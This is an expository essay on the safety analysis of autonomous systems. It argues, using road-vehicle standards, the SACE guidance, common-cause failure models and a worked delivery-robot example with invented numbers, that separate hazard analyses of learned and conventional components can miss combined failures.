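# When the Hazards of Learned Components and of Conventional Engineering Cannot Be Analysed Separately

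## Why the two kinds of hazard are analysed apart

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions without direct human control, such as a driverless car or a software agent built on a language model. Engineers build these systems from two kinds of component. Learned components, such as image detectors and driving policies, get their behaviour from training on data. Conventional components are all the other parts, such as sensors, cables, brakes and hand-written software.

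Safety engineers have analysed conventional components for decades. Methods for learned components are much newer, and writers of safety guidance have mostly added them to the older methods instead of rewriting the whole. The usual result is separate analysis, in which one team lists the hazards from learned components, another lists those from conventional components, and the project merges the two lists. Joint analysis instead treats combinations, such as a loose camera cable together with an overlooked pedestrian, as events in their own right.

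### Basic terms

Automatic emergency braking, which many cars now have, uses both learned and conventionally engineered components. A camera behind the windscreen films the road, and a trained detector picks out pedestrians and vehicles in the images. Hand-written software then estimates the time left before a collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not.

A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. Emergency braking has at least two hazards. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake hard on a motorway when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind. Neither is itself an accident, because the pedestrian may jump clear and the lorry driver may react in time.

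A fault is a defect or breakdown that makes a component depart from its specification. Engineers call a corroded connector that drops every third picture a random hardware fault, because it fails in one car at an unpredictable time. A programming mistake that confuses metres with feet is a systematic fault, because it is present in every car that leaves the factory.

A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in specification or performance that causes a hazard although nothing has broken. The International Organization for Standardization's road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), distinguishes two forms. The specification may have a gap, such as an uncommon road sign that it omits, or a part may reach the limit of its technical capability, such as a sensor's short range. Either can have no effect until some circumstance on the road, called the triggering condition, activates it. In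 one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The detector's low accuracy is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition.

A model error is a wrong or unsuitable output of a learned component, whatever caused it. If the detector reports an empty road while a pedestrian is crossing, that is a model error, whether the training data held too few pedestrians at dusk or the corroded connector dropped the pictures in which she appeared. The terms "fault" and "functional insufficiency" describe the cause of an error.

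A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For emergency braking, the evidence might include failure rates for the brake hardware and results from detection tests on a track.

### The assumption in the York guidance

The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy clearly states the assumption behind separate analysis in its *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), which lays out a process for building the safety case of an autonomous system. The guidance first appeared in 2022, and version 1.1 of July 2026 mainly changes the part on verification.

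The process has eight stages. A team defines where and under what conditions the system will operate (Stage 1), finds the scenarios in which its decisions could cause harm (Stage 2) and specifies what safe operation means (Stage 3). Stages 4 and 5 carry the resulting requirements down into the design, one level at a time. Stage 6 looks for hazardous failures that the design itself introduces, Stage 7 deals with operation outside the intended conditions, and Stage 8 covers verification.

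SACE supplements a conventional safety process, which Hawkins and colleagues assume is already running in parallel, with features they trace to established practice such as the aerospace guideline ARP 4754A. They describe only what autonomy adds or changes. A companion guide, AMLAS, covers the assurance of individual machine-learning components. In Note 6, at the start of Stage 2, they limit the guidance to hazardous scenarios related to autonomous technology and assume that somebody considers the conventional ones "concurrently and additionally". On a natural reading, this means that the conventional hazards are added to the list without changing the entries already on it.

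SACE's own format for hazardous scenarios does not fully separate the two kinds of hazard. Hawkins and colleagues describe each scenario by what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it takes. In one example, a robot following its planned path keeps its speed and direction although an object is in the way. To find such scenarios, they tabulate whether the object is really there, whether the robot's software has registered it, and which option the robot then selects. But they leave the software's incorrect representation of its surroundings out of the finished description, because it is only a hypothesised cause. The same entry therefore covers both a detector that missed the object and a sensor that had stopped working, and its wording does not show whether the hazard is an autonomy hazard or a conventional one.

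The process also deliberately links the two sides in several ways. The baseline safety process must include common-cause analysis throughout, which is a search for single events, such as heat or a bad update, that could disable several parts at once. Every stage connects to a feedback loop, so a discovery during design can send the team back to hazard identification. In Stage 3, a team may define a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions under which the system continues to operate after something has failed. For example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors continues at low speed, using only short-range sensors, until its passengers reach a safe place.

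Stage 6 goes furthest in treating faults and insufficiencies together. The team must analyse each component's known limitations, its known failure modes, and the conditions under which its performance may deteriorate. The standard techniques named for this work include failure modes and effects analysis, which examines what follows if a given part fails in a given way, and fault tree analysis, which traces an unwanted event back to its causes. Another technique, HAZOP, is adapted by giving its guidewords meanings suited to perception.

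None of the stages includes a procedure for combining conventional faults with model errors. Stage 4 checks each higher-level requirement against the lower-level ones that should satisfy it. Stage 5 asks designers to consider robustness, fault tolerance and runtime monitoring, but its definitions keep the two kinds of hazard apart, with robustness covering adverse situations that arise from an uncertain environment and fault tolerance covering faults in the system itself. A camera with a failing connector in heavy rain needs both at once. Stage 5 also requires a monitor to be independent of the components it monitors but allows it to take the same inputs, so a fault in a shared input could cause errors in both.

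The argument templates have a similar structure. In Stage 6, the safety case makes a separate claim for each hazardous failure on the list, so a combination of failures can have its own claim only if someone has listed it. Stage 8 covers combinations in test coverage, but the ones it names are combinations of environmental features. A team could build a joint analysis within SACE, using fault trees as a suitable notation, but it would have to decide for itself which combinations to analyse.

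### The same division in road vehicles

Road vehicle standards came to draw a similar distinction. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, appeared in 2011 and covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A system can malfunction only if it has a specification to depart from, and such a specification is hard to write for a machine-learned component.

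Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, identified five areas where machine learning fits the standard poorly. The first was the definition of a hazard, which required malfunctioning behaviour. If a driver overestimates the automation and stops watching the road, harm may follow without any malfunction. Another was the training set, which takes the place of a specification and is necessarily incomplete. For some tasks a complete specification may not exist, since nobody can write down in full what makes something a pedestrian. They also found that about 40 per cent of the standard's 34 techniques for individual software units did not apply to a learned component. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no counterpart in a neural network.

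Salay and colleagues still treated learned components partly as conventional software. If a network's connections change at random during operation, they regarded the cause as an ordinary fault in the software that runs it. They also held that the existing recommendations on failure analysis still applied, because the failures of a learned component, like most software failures, consist of a wrong output for some input.

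ISO then filled this gap with a second standard. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 reuses the older definition of a hazard but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous". It covers functional insufficiencies, including those of systems that use machine learning, and excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers. Each standard depends on the other, because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and ISO 21448 assumes that engineers have dealt with the faults.

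ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is a publicly available specification specifically for AI. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 to handle malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to handle their insufficiencies, so the two are treated separately within the learned component too. Hazard analysis and risk analysis are outside its scope and are still done at the level of the whole vehicle. It does include a safety analysis of the AI system, but ISO describes that analysis as "focused on insufficiencies".

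The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, when ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* and its companion parts replaced the 2011 series. A third edition is in preparation. A working group has drafted ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, and the timetable for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* scheduled the ballot on its draft for October 2026.

Outside the car industry, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), gives general guidance, and a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to follow. The project entry for Part 1 at the German standards institute, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, describes requirements for use with existing functional safety standards, so this specification too is a supplement. Part 3 will contain worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft, ISO/IEC's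 *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026.

### One blinded camera, several labels

Suppose a car with emergency braking drives towards a low sun, the camera image washes out, and the detector misses a pedestrian. The standard that applies to this hazard depends on what investigators find caused it.

| Finding | Label | Where the work belongs |
|---|---|---|
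| The camera met its specification, but the sun exceeded the brightness it can handle | Performance insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
| The specification left out low sun | Insufficiency of specification, or a systematic fault in the requirements | ISO 21448, arguably ISO 26262 |
| A programming mistake upset the camera's exposure control | Fault | ISO 26262 |
| The picture was usable, but the training data held few like it | Functional insufficiency of an AI system | ISO/PAS 8800, extending ISO 21448 |

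The second row is ambiguous, and ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults. ISO treats the two separately because they call for different measures. The standard's overview of causes also places the effects of the vehicle's surroundings, including weather, under both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. SACE uses different terms. Hawkins and colleagues describe almost the same case, a shuttle whose cameras work badly in intense sunlight at an acute angle to the road, and call it a "potentially hazardous failure" although no part has broken.

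Disagreement over labels does little harm as long as somebody deals with the hazard. The harder case is when several rows apply at once. For example, the exposure control might have a small defect that doesn't matter in ordinary light, while the detector can handle moderate glare but not much more. On an evening with a low sun, the defect pushes the picture just past what the detector can handle, and the car fails to brake. The fault team had tested the exposure control in daylight and judged the deviation harmless. The detector team had tested the detector in glare, but with a camera that had no defect. Both reports are accurate, but neither covers the defect and glare together.

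The definitions in ISO 21448 could cover this. A triggering condition is a condition of a scenario, scenarios consist of scenes, and a note to the definition of a scene allows it to include failures in parts of the system. A camera fault could therefore be part of what triggers an insufficiency in the detector. The standard also has a term, "multiple-point functional insufficiency", for insufficiencies that become dangerous only together, but its definition mentions only the insufficiencies of other elements, not their faults. Since the standard's scope excludes faults that fall under ISO 26262, a team could reasonably pass the exposure defect to its colleagues and not analyse it further.

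### Reasons for keeping the work apart

The first sound reason for the division is that the two kinds of hazard require different expertise. A specialist in brake circuits knows how solder joints age, and a machine-learning engineer knows how a detector behaves on pictures unlike its training data, but few people know both well. The British standards body BSI notes that a joint working group, with members from the international committee on AI and the one on functional safety, is writing TS 22440. The need for such a group suggests that the two communities have little overlap.

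The methods of analysis also differ. An engineer can inspect a circuit diagram or read a program line by line, but a trained network has no comparable structure to review, so much of the assessment has to rest on testing and on examining the data.

The two kinds of hazard are also assessed with different evidence. For a hardware part, the analyst can compare failure rates from long service with target values. For a detector, the analyst has an error rate measured on a sample of situations. As Salay and colleagues point out, that rate carries only a statistical guarantee and may not match the rate in operation. It would be careless to multiply the two rates as if they were the same kind of number. This is a fair argument for analysing the hazards separately, but analysts must still ask what happens when a hardware failure and a detection error both occur.

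Reuse is probably the strongest practical reason. A manufacturer with a proven process for brakes and wiring does not want to reopen it just because the car has a new detector. With a supplement such as SACE, it can keep the old process and add to it.

Analysing the two kinds of hazard together also creates many more cases to examine. If a system has 100 credible faults and 50 credible model errors, separate teams have 150 items to examine between them. Pairing each fault with each model error gives 5,000 combinations, even before considering different weather conditions. Nobody can analyse all of them in depth, so a proposal for joint analysis has to include a way of choosing which ones to examine.

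### An objection from within the car industry

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that research, standards and regulation separate "AI-related" from "non-AI-related" challenges too strictly. Their position paper, written by engineers from the Technical University of Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz and Infineon, supports this with reasoning and a short invented case rather than measurements.

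Their main reason is that many of the problems attributed to AI have another source. A car on public roads meets situations that its designers did not foresee, and it would do so even if all its software were hand-written. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has said that machine learning breaks the traditional engineering sequence, in which each design step has a matching test. Nolte and colleagues answer that the open world causes much of this disruption. If so, a team that leaves unforeseen situations to its AI specialists will neglect them in the rest of the car.

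They add that the boundary between AI and conventional software depends on the definition used. Under the European Union's AI Act, they argue, any sufficiently complex rule-based program could count as AI. The narrower definition in ISO/PAS 8800 requires a model that human knowledge does not completely define. The hand-written software that estimates the time to a collision might therefore count as AI under the Act but not under ISO/PAS 8800.

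Nolte and colleagues ask engineers to distinguish conceptually between risks that stem from the open world, from the complexity of the system and from the particular nature of AI models, because each calls for a different remedy. For example, more training data will not fix a specification that omits parked cars.

Under their proposal, engineers would first analyse hazards together, only in terms of the vehicle's behaviour, without deciding whether the cause would be an electrical failure, a sensor limitation, an AI model or a gap in the specification. They would then carry out specialist analyses under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, all starting from the same list of hazards and safety goals.

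In their case study, a car passes a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to brake in time, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. The ISO 21448 analysis then shows that the specification omitted hidden areas where a pedestrian may stand. This leads to a requirement on the AI side that the training data must contain such areas with labels.

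The shared list removes one weakness of separate analysis, since no team can overlook a hazard because it expected another team to list it. It helps less with combinations of causes, because the specialist analyses are again done separately once the list is complete. The case study covers only the analyses concerned with insufficiencies. It includes neither an electrical fault nor an analysis of how the car would perform in the same street if its camera also delivered every second picture late.

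## What must be true for separate analysis to be valid

If one team lists the hazards of the learned components and another lists those of the conventional components, the combined list is complete only if four conditions hold. The teams must have a complete description of the interfaces, the points where data, commands, power, timing or permissions pass between a learned and a conventional component. Conventional faults and model errors must occur independently of each other. Combinations of the two must cause no harm beyond what each causes alone. The safeguards on each side must work without relying on the other side.

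An invented robot that delivers parcels along the corridors of an office building illustrates these conditions. A camera at the front feeds a learned person detector, and hand-written software brakes when the detector reports somebody ahead. The robot also has an emergency stop that uses a range sensor instead of the camera and brakes when anything comes too close. All the numbers given for this robot are also invented.

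### How each condition can fail

Suppose the interface document for the camera specifies the size of each picture and how many arrive per second, but not how old a picture may be. When the camera software loses a picture, it sends the previous one again. The detector correctly finds nobody in the old picture, although somebody has just stepped out of a doorway. Because the interface document is incomplete, both components meet their specifications and neither team lists a hazard.

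Independence means that a fault leaves the probability of a model error unchanged. Dirt on the camera lens violates this condition because the detector misses more people when pictures are blurred. A blocked fan also violates it if the computer slows down when hot and the detector then skips pictures.

Even independent events can combine to cause harm that neither would cause alone. Say the robot normally detects people at 3 metres and needs 1 metre to stop. With worn brakes it needs 2 metres, so it still stops in time. If the detector picks someone up only at 1.5 metres, the robot also stops in time if its brakes are good. But if both happen at once, the robot hits the person. The emergency stop doesn't help, because it uses the same worn brakes.

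The condition on safeguards fails most easily when each team relies on the other's component to justify weaknesses in its own. The detector team accepts a certain number of missed people because it expects the emergency stop to protect them. The team responsible for the stop accepts a cheap range sensor because the detector finds nearly everybody. Each decision is reasonable as long as the other component works, but nobody has examined an encounter in which both fail.

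All four conditions hold for some hazards. While the robot sits on its charging dock, its wheels have no power and its detector is off, so an electrical engineer can fully analyse overheating in the charger without knowing anything about the detector.

### What the sum leaves out

Let F be a conventional fault, M a model error and H the hazard, all within one encounter between the robot and a person. For this robot, H means driving into the person, which may or may not cause an injury. P(F) is the probability of the fault, and P(M|F) is the probability of the model error when the fault is present. Every encounter belongs to one of four cases, and P(H) is the sum of what they contribute:

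- Fault and model error: P(F) × P(M|F) × P(H|F, M)
- Fault only: P(F) × P(not M|F) × P(H|F, not M)
- Model error only: P(not F) × P(M|not F) × P(H|not F, M)
- Neither: P(not F) × P(not M|not F) × P(H|not F, not M)

The fault team assumes a working detector, so it calculates the fault-only case, usually simplified to P(F) × P(H|F, not M). The detector team tests on sound hardware, so it calculates the case with only a model error, usually simplified to P(M|not F) × P(H|not F, M). Both simplifications drop a factor that is at most 1, so they never underestimate the result. The "neither" case covers encounters in which everything works and the robot still hits somebody, such as a person who trips and falls against it. For simplicity, this case is set to zero in the robot's numbers.

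Nobody calculates the case with both. Separate analysis therefore leaves out P(F) × P(M|F) × P(H|F, M).

This term is negligible if the fault is rare enough. It cannot exceed P(F), however badly the detector performs during the fault, because no probability exceeds 1. If the acceptable rate is one collision in a million encounters and the fault occurs in one encounter in a billion, the analyst can ignore the term.

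The omitted term, for the fault (F) and the model error (M) occurring together, is also negligible if the two are independent and each causes harm alone. Suppose F occurs in 0.001 of encounters, M occurs in 0.0001, and either one alone leads to a collision one time in ten. The separate analyses then give a total collision probability of 0.00011 per encounter. Even if F and M together always caused a collision, the omitted term would be 0.0000001, less than a thousandth of that total.

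Many safety-critical designs don't meet the second requirement, because their designers deliberately made single failures harmless. According to McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, traditional safety engineering usually aims for designs in which no single point of failure causes a hazard. In a design that fully achieves this, the fault-only and model-error-only cases contribute no risk, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from combinations. That risk may be tolerable, but the separate results don't show how large it is.

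This calculation depends on all four conditions. A complete interface description ensures that the lists include the relevant faults and errors. Independence allows the analyst to use the ordinary error rate in place of P(M|F). The other two conditions concern P(H|F, M). This probability must be no higher than one would expect from each event alone, and any safeguard that lowers the risk from a model error must still work when the fault is present.

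### The robot in numbers

Now let F be a dirty lens that passes the camera's self-test. The dirt counts as a conventional fault because it reduces picture quality below the camera's specification. F occurs in 0.001 of encounters. The detector misses a person with probability 0.0001 if the lens is clean and 0.2 if it is dirty. The emergency stop fails with probability 0.01, and a collision requires both a missed person and a failed stop.

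The detector team tests with clean lenses and finds 0.0001 misses per encounter. Multiplying this by the probability that the stop fails gives 0.000001 collisions per encounter. The fault team considers a dirty lens but assumes that the detector still finds the person, so it adds nothing to the total.

With the dependence included, the miss rate is 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.2, or about 0.0003. Dirty lenses account for two thirds of all misses, although they occur in only one encounter in a thousand. The collision rate rises to about 0.000003.

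But the range sensor sits close to the camera, so the same dirt may cover both. If the stop fails half the time when dirt is present, the collision rate is 0.999 × 0.0001 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.0001, which is a hundred times the separate estimate.

| Analysis | Misses per encounter | Collisions per encounter | Collisions in a fleet with 10,000 encounters a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | One in 100 days |
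| Dirt affects the detector | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | Three in 100 days |
| Dirt affects the detector and the stop | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | One a day |

These calculations assume that the detector and the stop fail independently for a given lens condition. Dark clothing may be hard to see in a blurred picture and may also reflect little of the range sensor's light, in which case the two would fail together more often. At worst, the stop would fail every time the detector did, and the collision rate would equal the miss rate of 0.0003.

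Separate analysis is good enough here if the omitted term is less than a tenth of the separate estimate. By the same formula, that means fewer than one encounter in 20,000 can involve a dirty lens if dirt affects only the detector, and fewer than one in a million if it also affects the stop. A cleaning schedule that meets the first limit could be far too lax for the second.

Measuring each component more carefully would not reveal the problem. Suppose both teams replace their test results with field data that include dirty lenses. They now correctly measure the detector's average miss rate as 0.0003 and the stop's average failure rate as 0.0105, which is hard to distinguish from the original 0.01. Multiplying these averages gives about 0.000003 collisions per encounter, but the true rate is 32 times as high because the failures occur in the same encounters.

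### Dependent failures in independent work

Software engineers had the same difficulty with N-version programming, a method proposed in the 1970s. Several programmers write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, and the system uses the output that the majority of versions produce. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

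*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the experimenters ran it on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer on 99 per cent of cases. But more than one version failed on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so that the individual failure rates would imply if failures were independent, and eight versions failed together on two of those cases.

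The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give wrong answers when the computer rounds numbers. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone.

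Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from a single application and from short programs of at most about 1,000 lines. It showed that the reliability of N-version programming can be lower than independence predicts, not that the method never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misstated what they had done. The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with them.

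Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already derived the probability that two versions of a program fail on the same input. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose versions would fail on x. If two programmers are chosen at random from this population, both of their versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². The probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs. If failures were independent, it would be the square of the average of θ. The actual probability exceeds this by the variance of θ, which is zero only if θ is constant, meaning that every input is equally hard.

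Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin shows tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin shows tails half the time, so the probability of two tails would be 0.25 if the tosses were independent overall. The actual probability is half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6², or 0.26. The tosses are independent within each condition but dependent overall, like the robot's detector and stop.

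The difference can be much larger than this. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, a version fails on average on one input in 5,000, and nearly 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures in any version. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, but it takes seventeen when difficult inputs cause joint failures. Eckhardt and Lee had to choose the spread of difficulty themselves because hardly any data existed, so the example doesn't show how large the difference typically is.

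The robot's detector and emergency stop have less in common than two programs written from one specification. They use different sensors and different principles, so their designers are unlikely to have made the same mistake. But their failures may still be dependent, because both components sit on the same robot, in the same dust, and draw power from the same battery.

For two unlike components, the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's result becomes a covariance. The probability that both fail is the product of their average failure probabilities plus the covariance of their failure probabilities across conditions. The covariance can be negative, as when a camera works badly in the dark and a range sensor works badly in bright sunlight. The two then tend to fail at different times, so multiplying their averages overstates the risk that both fail. In the robot, where dirt affects both, the covariance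 accounts for about 97 per cent of collisions.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures have to be extremely rare. The robot shows the difficulty on a smaller scale. A trial of 10,000 encounters with no collisions would fit the estimate from separate analysis of one collision in a million encounters. But if the true rate were a hundred times higher, the same trial would still have more than a one-in-three chance of ending without a collision.

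### Common-cause factors

Reliability engineers have long allowed for dependence between hardware parts. McDermid and colleagues distinguish common mode failures from common cause failures. In a common mode failure, systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. Common cause failures include those that follow a flood or a loss of cooling. Dirt on the robot is a common cause of two different failures, because it blurs the camera's pictures and blocks the range sensor's signal.

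The simplest numerical treatment of common-cause failure is the beta factor, which the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 suggests. Beta is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Suppose two redundant pumps each fail to start with probability 0.01, and beta is 5 per cent. Both then fail with a probability of about 0.0006, against 0.0001 if their failures were independent. The common cause accounts for 0.0005 of this, so slightly reducing each pump's other failures would hardly change the total.

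Nuclear engineers estimate such factors from decades of operating records. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, give recent figures for US plants. When a motor-driven pump fails to start, a second one fails from the same cause about 1 per cent of the time. If the cause is environmental, such as heat, vibration or debris, the figure rises to about 3.5 per cent. They caution that the figures for individual causes are more uncertain because they combine data from dissimilar components.

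The corresponding figure for the robot is much worse. The stop works 99 per cent of the time overall, but if dirt affects both sensors, it fails in about a third of the encounters in which the detector misses somebody.

Nuclear engineering, an established discipline, uses common-cause factors instead of simply multiplying failure probabilities. These factors are less useful as a ready-made correction for learned components because they describe groups of redundant components that do the same job. Even for those groups, data are becoming scarce. According to Ma and colleagues, the number of common-cause events in the database fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020. No comparable records exist for combinations such as a dirty lens and a missed pedestrian.

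A single factor also suits some dependencies better than others. Ma and colleagues recommend modelling dependencies explicitly in the logic of the risk assessment when failures of digital control systems affect several components at once, possibly in different systems. The dirt on the robot's lens should be modelled the same way, because the engineers know how it causes both failures and can do something about it.

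### Contracts between components

The best defence of separate analysis comes from computer science research on verifying large systems in pieces. An assume-guarantee contract specifies what a component expects from its surroundings and what it must do in return (Incer Romeo, 2022, *The Algebra of Contracts*). *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) develops a version for projects in which designers in different places work on one system. Each team can work alone, provided somebody checks that the guarantees on one side satisfy the assumptions on the other.

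For the robot, the detector's contract might assume a clean lens and guarantee at most 0.0001 misses per encounter. The camera's contract might guarantee only that the camera has passed its self-test. Anyone who compares the two contracts can see that passing the self-test does not imply a clean lens. The teams can therefore find the gap before anyone builds the robot, without learning each other's methods.

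Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, applied the idea to an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway with the help of a camera and a neural network. They divided the system into M₁, the controller and the motion of the aircraft, and M₂, the camera and the network. The required property P was that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. Their rule has two premises:

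- M₁ satisfies P whenever assumption A about M₂ holds.
- M₂ satisfies A in all circumstances.

If both premises are true, the complete system satisfies P. An algorithm derived the weakest A from M₁, which rules out only the sequences of network outputs that could take the aircraft off the taxiway. This established the first premise without any analysis of the network.

Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check of the second premise infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. Instead, they used A as a monitor that checks the network's outputs while the aircraft is moving. The aircraft's true position is not normally available, since the network is there to estimate it, so the monitor has to use a stricter version of A that refers only to the estimates.

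Contracts for learned components usually cover limited conditions. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes perception contracts, which bound a perception module's output in at least some of the environments it could encounter. Researchers have built such contracts from data and used them to prove, for example, that a car with a vision-based system stays in its lane. The proof applies only where the bounds hold, so if all the data came from cameras with clean lenses, the proof does not extend to cameras with dirty ones.

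Definitions of a contract differ on what happens outside those conditions. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a system satisfies a contract if the assumption implies the guarantee, which is automatically true when the assumption is false. The robot's detector could therefore miss every fifth person through a dirty lens and still satisfy its contract. Other formulations treat the assumption as a requirement on the rest of the system, so the design is incorrect if the assumption fails. This is safer, but someone still has to check whether the lens is clean.

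A more informative contract would also include a guarantee for bad conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides a system's operating conditions into situations, such as a rainy night with little wind, and estimates a component's reliability separately for each one. It then weights the results by how often each situation occurs. Applying the method to an object detector for road scenes exposed weaknesses in particular situations that a single overall failure probability had not shown. For the robot, the situations would be a clean lens and a dirty lens, with miss rates of 0.0001 and 0.2.

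The team would first have to recognise dirt on the lens as a situation. The examples Herd and colleagues give, weather and lighting, are conditions outside the system, whereas dirt on the lens is a condition of the system itself. They also evaluate only individual components. The robot's collision rate depends on the combination of several contracts, which they leave to future work.

A contract can also fail because its terms are ambiguous. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces lose the meaning that the contracts depend on. The robot's detector might send "no person" both when it clearly sees an empty corridor and when it can't make out anything. The braking software receives the same message in both cases and lets the robot keep driving.

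Contracts therefore support separate analysis only if the teams first agree on the assumptions and the meaning of each signal, and somebody checks the assumptions against faults as well as normal operation. Each team can then use its own methods for the rest of the analysis.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, who ran the N-version experiment with Knight, has since argued that safety is a property of the whole system and emerges from the way its parts interact. A component can be reliable, meaning that it always meets its specification, and still contribute to an accident, while another can fail without endangering anyone.

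One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. The most probable explanation is that its legs vibrated briefly as they unfolded during the descent. Sensors registered the vibration, and the software treated the signal as contact with the ground and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. On this account, no part was broken, since the vibration was normal for the legs and the software responded to the signal as its requirements specified.

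Leveson concludes that engineers should start with the constraints the whole system must satisfy, such as keeping the engines running until touchdown, and ask how the system's design could fail to enforce them. Her analysis method, STPA, is based on this approach. For the robot, the constraint would be that it never drives into a person. An analyst who starts there has a reason to consider the camera, the detector and the emergency stop together, whoever built them.

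Experience with reusable parts supports her on at least one point. McDermid and colleagues discuss analysing a component before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into, which ISO 26262 permits. One of them advised on an electric car motor that manufacturers might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle and each front wheel, or only at the back. The analysts had to consider every arrangement, which was more complex than analysing an actual car.

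Leveson's position mainly changes the order of separate analysis, so that the hazards of the complete system come first and the work on components follows from them. The proposal by Nolte and colleagues for a shared list of vehicle-level hazards is similar. Component analysis is still necessary, because somebody has to know how quickly the robot's brakes wear and how often its detector misses people. Leveson's position also does not give a probability of collision.

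### The need to divide the system somewhere

One objection is that any analysis must divide the system somewhere, because nobody can study a whole robot as a single object, let alone a car in traffic. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends verifying components locally because a faithful model of a complete system with learned components is generally intractable. If some boundary is unavoidable, the one between learned and conventional components at least matches how expertise is divided among the people doing the work.

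The premise is correct, but some boundaries are much better than others. A good boundary has few interactions across it, so a short list of assumptions can describe them all. In the robot, the boundary between learned and conventional components separates the camera from the detector, even though a camera fault affects the detector more than any other part.

Păsăreanu and colleagues drew the boundary differently, putting the camera and the network on the same side. If the robot's engineers did the same, one team would be responsible for everything from the lens to the detector's output. That team would include misses caused by dirty lenses in its miss rate and report 0.0003 instead of 0.0001. To do this, it would need only one additional member who understands cameras.

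Even when the detector and the emergency stop are analysed separately, someone has to examine how their failures are related. Multiplying the two teams' results gives only about 0.000003 collisions per encounter. To get the correct figure of 0.0001, the teams need to know how often the stop fails in encounters where the detector has already missed a person. A contract for the stop should therefore state its failure probability under the conditions that make the detector fail, as well as on average.

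Analysts can limit the joint work by discarding many pairs of faults and model errors in groups. If a fault is much rarer than the collision rate that the project tolerates, they can discard all of its pairs at once, because the pairs' total contribution cannot exceed the probability of the fault. They need to keep count of what they discard, since many individually negligible faults may add up to a significant risk.

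## Finding the points where the two analyses meet

Many faults never affect a learned component or its safeguards, and engineers can leave those to separate analysis. To find the ones that do, they need a map of the interfaces and of what each side assumes about the other. They can draw it up in six steps:

1. Draw how data and commands flow through the system, from the sensors to the brakes.
2. Mark every interface between a learned and a conventional component.
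3. Write down what each side assumes about the other.
4. Ask how each assumption could fail without anybody noticing.
5. Trace the effect of that failure until it either leads to a hazard or meets a safeguard that still works.
6. Name one person who is responsible for the interface.

On such a drawing of the delivery robot, the person detector has only two interfaces, one that receives pictures from the camera and one that sends its reports to the braking software.

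The detector team assumes that the pictures reaching the detector are sharp and recent. The camera team assumes that the detector can cope with an occasional bad picture. The camera team's assumption is easier to overlook, because a camera's specification describes its pictures but not what the detector can tolerate.

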